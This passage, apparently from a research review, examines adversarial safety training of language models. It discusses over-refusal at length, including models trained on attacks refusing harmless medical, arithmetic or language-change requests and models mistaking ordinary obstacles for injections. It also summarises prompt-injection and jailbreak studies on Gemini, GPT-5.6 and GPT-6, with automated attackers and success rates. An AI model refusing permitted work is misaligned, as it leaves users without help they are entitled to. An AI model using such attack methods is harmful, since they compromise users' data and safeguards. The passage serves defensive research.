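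These results are strong evidence against the idea that a varied but fixed attack set is enough. They don't show that variety is useless, because Nasr and colleagues didn't compare the three models with versions trained on narrower sets. The three models' training attacks also came from a mix of simple rules and automated searches, which may not be as broad as the best collections of human tactics. And an attacker with enough attempts can defeat a model even if varied training has made it much harder to break, so models with attack success rates near 100% can still differ in how hard they are to break.

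Nasr and colleagues draw a comparison with image classifiers, where adversarial training has worked only when developers optimised the attacks during training, and only against the types of attack they used. This supports self-play but doesn't guarantee that it will work. One of the twelve defences, a detector called Data Sentinel, was trained with a game-like objective meant to prepare it for adaptive attackers, and it also failed.

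More than 500 people took part in an online competition that Nasr and colleagues organised. On a selection of scenarios and defences, the automated attacker succeeded in 69% of cases, while the competitors as a group succeeded in all of them. A case counted as broken if any competitor succeeded, so the competitors' result reflects the best of many people rather than a typical attacker.

### Gemini's old attacks and new ones

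Google DeepMind ran fixed and adaptive tests on the same production model. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, generated thousands of successful attacks across many tools, conversations and types of private data. They trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore the attacks and finish the user's task. They replayed 1,799 attacks that had been written against Gemini 2.0 and involved tools absent from the training data. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

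New attacks produced different results. The table shows how often three automated attackers stole a simulated passport number after optimising their attacks against each model. TAP and Actor Critic write ordinary language, while Beam Search adds random-looking tokens. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attacker | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
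|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%, so training helped even with a tool the model hadn't been trained on. But a real attacker would use whichever method worked best, and TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time with the calendar. Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests, they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

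The training data covered many tools and topics but came from three attack algorithms, which also provided the tests. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much protection carries over to other attack methods. Gemini 2.5 is more capable than Gemini 2.0, and better instruction-following can make a model easier to attack, so comparing the two may understate the effect of training.

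In this case, a written warning not to reveal private information helped more than the training did. With the warning in the prompt, TAP's calendar attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning suits this simple test and would work less well against more complex attacks.

### Tests by outsiders and later models

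Most of the evidence on GPT-5.6 comes from OpenAI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that the published rates describe results in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a real breach, and calls for independent testing.

OpenAI says it spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security company Penligent, attributes this finding to OpenAI's own safety report for GPT-5.6. OpenAI says it fixed the specific attacks before release.

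Strong results on prompt injection therefore didn't mean that the model could resist skilled people seeking harmful help. This fits earlier experiments, where models did best against the kinds of attack they had trained on, since GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the institute's experts may have been stronger attackers than those in the injection tests.

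The software developer Simon Willison, who follows prompt injection closely, thinks the companies' training has made such attacks much harder. He still advises against using these models where an injection could do irreversible damage, even after a test in which 6,000 attempts failed. If those attempts were independent and equally skilled, their failure would rule out a success rate above about 0.05%, but a more sophisticated attacker could succeed more often.

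OpenAI reports further gains in two later models, which it released to ChatGPT users in October 2026 and covers in its safety report *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, and the smaller Luna resisted 99.79% and 95.80%, according to 鲍's Chinese news article *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. Both also resisted jailbreaks spread over several messages better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, however many attempts the attacker had. The gains can't be credited to GPT-Red alone, because OpenAI had also updated its safety training data. GPT-Red was again involved in both the training and the injection tests.

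In the same report's tests of whether the models respect restrictions, the models sometimes mistook an ordinary obstacle for a prompt injection. OpenAI treats this as a problem for interpreting the tests, but it could also mean that training against injections has made the models suspicious of legitimate instructions.

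## Refusal of harmless requests

A model that refuses every request has a defence rate of 100% but is useless. We can't use the defence rate alone to distinguish it from a model that recognises attacks. Before crediting varied attack sets with making a model more robust, we also need to know how often it refuses harmless requests.

### What the cross-attack tests leave open

The two main cross-attack tests measured general ability instead of refusal of harmless requests. Lee and colleagues report no loss of performance on other tasks. Yun and colleagues found almost no change on six benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school arithmetic). Researchers usually score five of those six by comparing the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, so the model has no chance to refuse. GSM8K requires a written answer, and Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 11.5% on it after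 fine-tuning, compared with 9.9% before. The model therefore wasn't refusing everything, but arithmetic problems look nothing like attacks, so this score doesn't show whether it refuses harmless requests that resemble them.

Yun and colleagues ran these benchmarks only on Qwen, but their most striking defence result came from Llama 3.2 3B. After training on the Active Attacks set, it scored 100.00% against all six generators, with no variation between runs. A model could get this score by recognising every attack or by refusing every request.

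Several of the printed attacks seem harmless. Besides the question about treating tetanus, they include requests for a plan to keep other people off one's own network, for Spain's laws against attacking people, and for a US senator's phone number. Llama Guard treats specialised medical, legal and financial advice as a hazard, so an ordinary helpful answer can count as a successful attack. Yun and colleagues don't mention including harmless requests with helpful answers in the fine-tuning data. The models may therefore have learned to refuse ordinary medical questions, but Yun and colleagues didn't measure this.

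### How researchers test for over-refusal

Over-refusal tests use harmless prompts that look harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. An early test, XSTest, has 250 handwritten prompts of this kind. Its developers found that many false refusals came from models reacting to particular words, according to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026). A later test, OR-Bench, has 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories.

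Researchers still use both OR-Bench and XSTest, often in reduced form. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 962 prompts from the first and 214 from the second. A language model sorted the responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and both kinds of refusal counted as over-refusal. This method catches evasive replies that a search for phrases such as "I can't" would miss.

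Low scores on the older over-refusal tests are no longer very informative about leading models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public collections and found these tests nearly saturated. To get harder cases, the researchers wrote new requests and kept those that Claude Opus 5 refused at least once in four attempts.

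*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that invoking legal authority made small models more likely to refuse, and it cites a similar result for authorised work in cybersecurity. Jailbreaks often include false claims of authority, so safety training may have made models more likely to refuse requests that include genuine claims too. If so, adding more such jailbreaks to an attack set could make these refusals more common.

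### A broad attack set with and without harmless prompts

The clearest measurements come from *WildTeaming at Scale*. GPT-4 wrote the harmless prompts in the paper's WildJailbreak dataset, following the categories in XSTest. Jiang and colleagues disguised these prompts with the same jailbreak tactics they had used on the harmful requests.

They then trained versions of Llama 2 7B with and without the harmless prompts, using 50,000 examples of each included type. The table gives the attack success rate on two kinds of attack and the refusal rate on two kinds of harmless prompt.

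| Added training prompts | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | XSTest prompts refused | Disguised harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| Plain harmful | 58.2% | 49.3% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Plain harmful and harmless | 57.5% | 43.7% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Disguised harmful | 1.0% | 44.3% | 7.2% | 54.8% |
| Disguised harmful and harmless | 2.5% | 16.0% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
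| All harmful | 0.2% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| All four types | 1.7% | 14.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% |

The model trained on all the harmful prompts and no harmless ones had the highest defence rate against WildJailbreak attacks, but it refused more than half of the disguised harmless prompts. Jiang and colleagues also average the defence rate with the share of harmless prompts that the model answers. On this measure, a model that refuses everything scores 50%, the model trained only on harmful prompts scores 72.7%, and the one trained on all four types of prompt scores 98.4%.

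Suppose a deployed model receives 100,000 requests, including 100 disguised attacks and 2,000 harmless requests that resemble them. At the rates in the table, the model trained only on harmful prompts would stop essentially all the attacks but refuse 1,088 of the harmless requests. The model trained on all four types would let through about two attacks and refuse 32 harmless requests.

XSTest, which measures over-refusal, almost entirely missed the problem in the model trained only on disguised harmful prompts. That model refused 54.8% of disguised harmless prompts, but it refused fewer XSTest prompts than the model with no added safety data. XSTest prompts are short and plain, so they reveal little about a model that has learned to refuse anything resembling a jailbreak. Over-refusal tests need to include harmless prompts that resemble the attacks used in training.

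The harmless prompts also improved protection against outside attacks. Adding disguised harmless prompts to the disguised harmful ones cut the success rate of DAN attacks from 44.3% to 16.0%. The shortcut argument predicts this, because a disguise that also appears with harmless requests no longer signals harm. Some of the robustness that researchers credit to varied attacks could therefore come from varied harmless prompts.

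The comparison has two weaknesses. The sets with harmless prompts were twice as large, which may explain some of the improvement on DAN attacks. The disguised harmless test prompts also came from the same generator as the training prompts, so refusal rates on real requests may be higher than the measured 1.6% and 2.8%.

### Ordinary harmless data may not be enough

Developers often mix ordinary instructions into safety fine-tuning to keep a model helpful. Xue and colleagues compared using about 22,000 ordinary instructions with using 248 matched harmless prompts, which they made by rewriting the harmful training prompts to remove the harmful intent. The table shows refusal rates on five kinds of harmless request and the average attack success rate on three collections of harmful prompts for a Llama 3 model whose original safeguards had been removed.

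| Harmless training data | Everyday requests | JailbreakBench harmless prompts | Arithmetic | Database queries | Hard OR-Bench prompts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 5.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 16.8% | 83.4% |
| Ordinary instructions | 57.2% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 0.5% |
| Matched prompts | 21.1% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 5.4% | 59.2% | 4.4% |

With ordinary instructions, the model refused almost everything, including nearly all the arithmetic problems. Its defence rate was still about 99.5%, similar to the best results in the cross-attack tests. Safety fine-tuning can therefore produce an excellent defence rate through near-blanket refusal. Yun and colleagues' models may not have behaved the same way, and Qwen's GSM8K score suggests that at least one didn't.

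The matched prompts reduced over-refusal far more with about a ninetieth as much harmless data, but average attack success rose from 0.5% to 4.4%. They worked much better on arithmetic than on sensitive-looking requests, more than half of which the model still refused. Xue and colleagues say that their method brought refusals below the original level, but in their own results for this model, refusals were above that level on all five tests. The pattern was similar for a Qwen2.5 model, which refused an average of 67% of requests after training with ordinary instructions and 28% with matched prompts.

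Xue and colleagues measure both attack success and over-refusal by searching for refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". An answer that apologises and then helps would count as a refusal, and an attack that gets a harmless but irrelevant reply would count as successful. The differences are large enough that this method probably doesn't change the overall conclusion.

### Whether variety sharpens or widens refusal

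A more varied attack set could reduce over-refusal. If its prompts use many wordings and subjects, harmful intent is the main thing they share, and a model that learns to detect that intent should still answer harmless requests. A narrow set lets the model rely on a surface feature instead. For instance, over-refusal rose sharply when Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a model on past-tense attacks.

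Variety could also increase refusals of harmless requests, because every new topic or style brings harmless words and formats with it. A model trained on attacks about networks, medicine and law might refuse harmless questions about all three, whereas one trained on near-copies of a question about network access might do so only for networks.

If the target model can't distinguish attacks from their harmless look-alikes, the coverage model's formula gives both its defence rate and its refusal rate on the look-alikes. With 60% spillover, expanding the attack set from one kind of attack to ten would raise both rates from 64% to 100%, so all of the apparent gain in robustness would come from refusing more of both attacks and look-alikes.

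The WildJailbreak results suggest that harmless training data largely determines which effect is stronger. Training on plain harmful requests in 13 risk categories caused little over-refusal, probably because the general training data already contained many plain harmless requests. Training on disguised harmful prompts caused a lot of over-refusal until Jiang and colleagues added disguised harmless ones. But they didn't compare a narrow set of disguises with a broad one, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

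Bianchi and colleagues found that exaggerated refusals increased as they added more safety examples. Since 500 to 1,000 examples had already made their models much less harmful, further examples may have reduced helpfulness more than they improved safety. A varied set that achieves the same protection with fewer examples could reduce exaggerated refusals simply because it is smaller.

Kang and colleagues come close to the design needed to separate these effects. They varied how they selected the attacks, but kept two harmless prompts for every harmful one and drew every refusal from the same 20 templates. Testing the resulting models on harmless prompts that resemble attacks would show whether more varied selection changes over-refusal. However, their harmless training prompts were plain requests, which may do little to stop a model from refusing disguised harmless ones.

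### Rewarding variety in attacks and harmless prompts

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines an explicit reward for variety with a penalty for over-refusal. An attacker and a target train together, starting from 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless requests. The attacker rewrites each request and succeeds if the target answers a harmful request unsafely or refuses a harmless one.

The attacker labels each prompt with one of 12 risk categories and one of ten attack styles, which gives 120 possible combinations. It earns a bonus for filling combinations that are rare in an archive of earlier successes:

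bonus = increase in entropy from the new prompt / largest increase any combination would give

Entropy here measures how evenly the archive covers the combinations, and the bonus is zero if entropy falls. In a simplified archive with three combinations containing eight, two and zero prompts, a new prompt earns nothing in the first, about 0.33 in the second and 1 in the empty third. Failed attacks earn half the bonus. Mislabelled prompts could earn an undeserved bonus, so Yu and colleagues also audited the labels.

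The attacker also rewrites harmless requests, so the same styles can appear with both harmful and harmless content, as in WildJailbreak. The target gets one reward for a safe answer and another for correctly choosing whether to refuse. If each reward is worth one point, a target that always refuses gets two points for every harmful prompt and none for every harmless one. On an equal mix, it averages one point out of a possible two, so always refusing isn't the best strategy.

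Yu and colleagues report better resistance to unfamiliar attacks with general capabilities intact. DACE also replays old attacks to keep the target from forgetting its earlier defences, so the overall improvement can't be credited to variety alone. Isolating the effect of variety would require training with and without the variety bonus, keeping the replay and the over-refusal penalty in both runs, and comparing defence and over-refusal.

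### Over-refusal in GPT-5.6

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for over-refusal but has published little evidence from the tests. In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI acknowledges that a model can appear safer by refusing more. The company says that over-refusal tests it designed itself showed no effect on normal capabilities. Neither the announcement nor the paper by Wallace and colleagues gives a refusal rate, so outsiders can't tell how hard the tests were or how large a change they could have detected.

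Training on some of GPT-Red's attacks could encourage over-refusal. In one example, the system instructions forbid emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese. The automatic grader treats Chinese characters as a violation, so a normal reply in Chinese counts as a successful attack. Wallace and colleagues say that attackers often exploit ambiguities like this. Training a model to resist such prompts might teach it to refuse ordinary requests to change language, much as the tetanus question might teach a model to refuse medical questions.

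The jailbreak test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has the usual limitation that a model could score perfectly by refusing everything, because harmless responses get good scores. Another test in the same document shows how to avoid this. It measures whether a model working on files avoids overwriting a user's changes, and then whether it also finishes the task correctly, which a model that did nothing would fail to do. GPT-5.5 scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on avoidance alone, 0.88 to 0.83, but both score 0.44 on the combined measure.

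Users also encounter restrictions that don't come from fine-tuning. GPT-5.6 Sol has separate cybersecurity safeguards that block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. OpenAI concedes that the safeguards can hinder legitimate users and lets people retry blocked prompts on a less capable model. A product can therefore block harmless work often even if its model has a low refusal rate.

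### Collecting harmless prompts

If harmless training prompts need to match the attacks, a broader attack set needs a broader harmless set. Xue and colleagues rewrite each attack to remove its harmful intent, so the harmless set grows with the attack set. Another option is to use harmless prompts that already look like jailbreaks and train the model on its own helpful answers to them.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes the second approach, using disguised harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. An eight-billion-parameter model answered each prompt four times. If at least one answer wasn't a refusal, the researchers kept the prompt and used one of the non-refusals for training. The model refused 17.5% of the time, and 91% of the prompts passed the filter.

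The refusals were concentrated on certain prompts. If every prompt had the same 17.5% chance of refusal, the model would refuse all four times for only about 0.1% of them. It did so for 9%, and those prompts accounted for about half of all refusals. The filter therefore discards the harmless prompts that the model refuses most consistently, which are the ones it most needs to learn to answer. Another model or a person could write helpful answers to these prompts so that they can be kept in the training data.

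### Safe partial answers

Even with matched prompts, it is hard to decide how a model should respond to a request that could be either harmful or harmless. A question about how a poison affects the body could come from a nurse, a novelist or someone planning a poisoning. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI propose judging the safety of the answer instead of guessing the user's intent. They train the model to help as much as safety rules allow, for instance by explaining a topic in general terms but leaving out instructions someone could use to cause harm. They used this approach for GPT-5 and report that it improved both safety and helpfulness, with the largest safety gains on these ambiguous requests.

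In GPT-Red's training on harmful requests, a rubric scores how close the target's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer, and the target can lower that score by refusing or by giving a safe alternative. This reward doesn't favour a helpful alternative over a refusal, so any incentive to be helpful has to come from other training. DACE's rewards discourage even safe partial answers to harmful prompts, because with equal weights such an answer earns nothing, while a refusal earns two points.

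Researchers could apply the same idea to attack sets, most of which pair every prompt with a refusal. For TRIDENT, Wu and colleagues already use a template that requires constructive help alongside an explanation of the harm. In a set like the one Yun and colleagues built, the tetanus question would get an ordinary medical answer, and a question about weaknesses in a hospital's supply chain might get general advice on making it safer. Varied attacks would then teach the model what to leave out of an answer as well as when to refuse.
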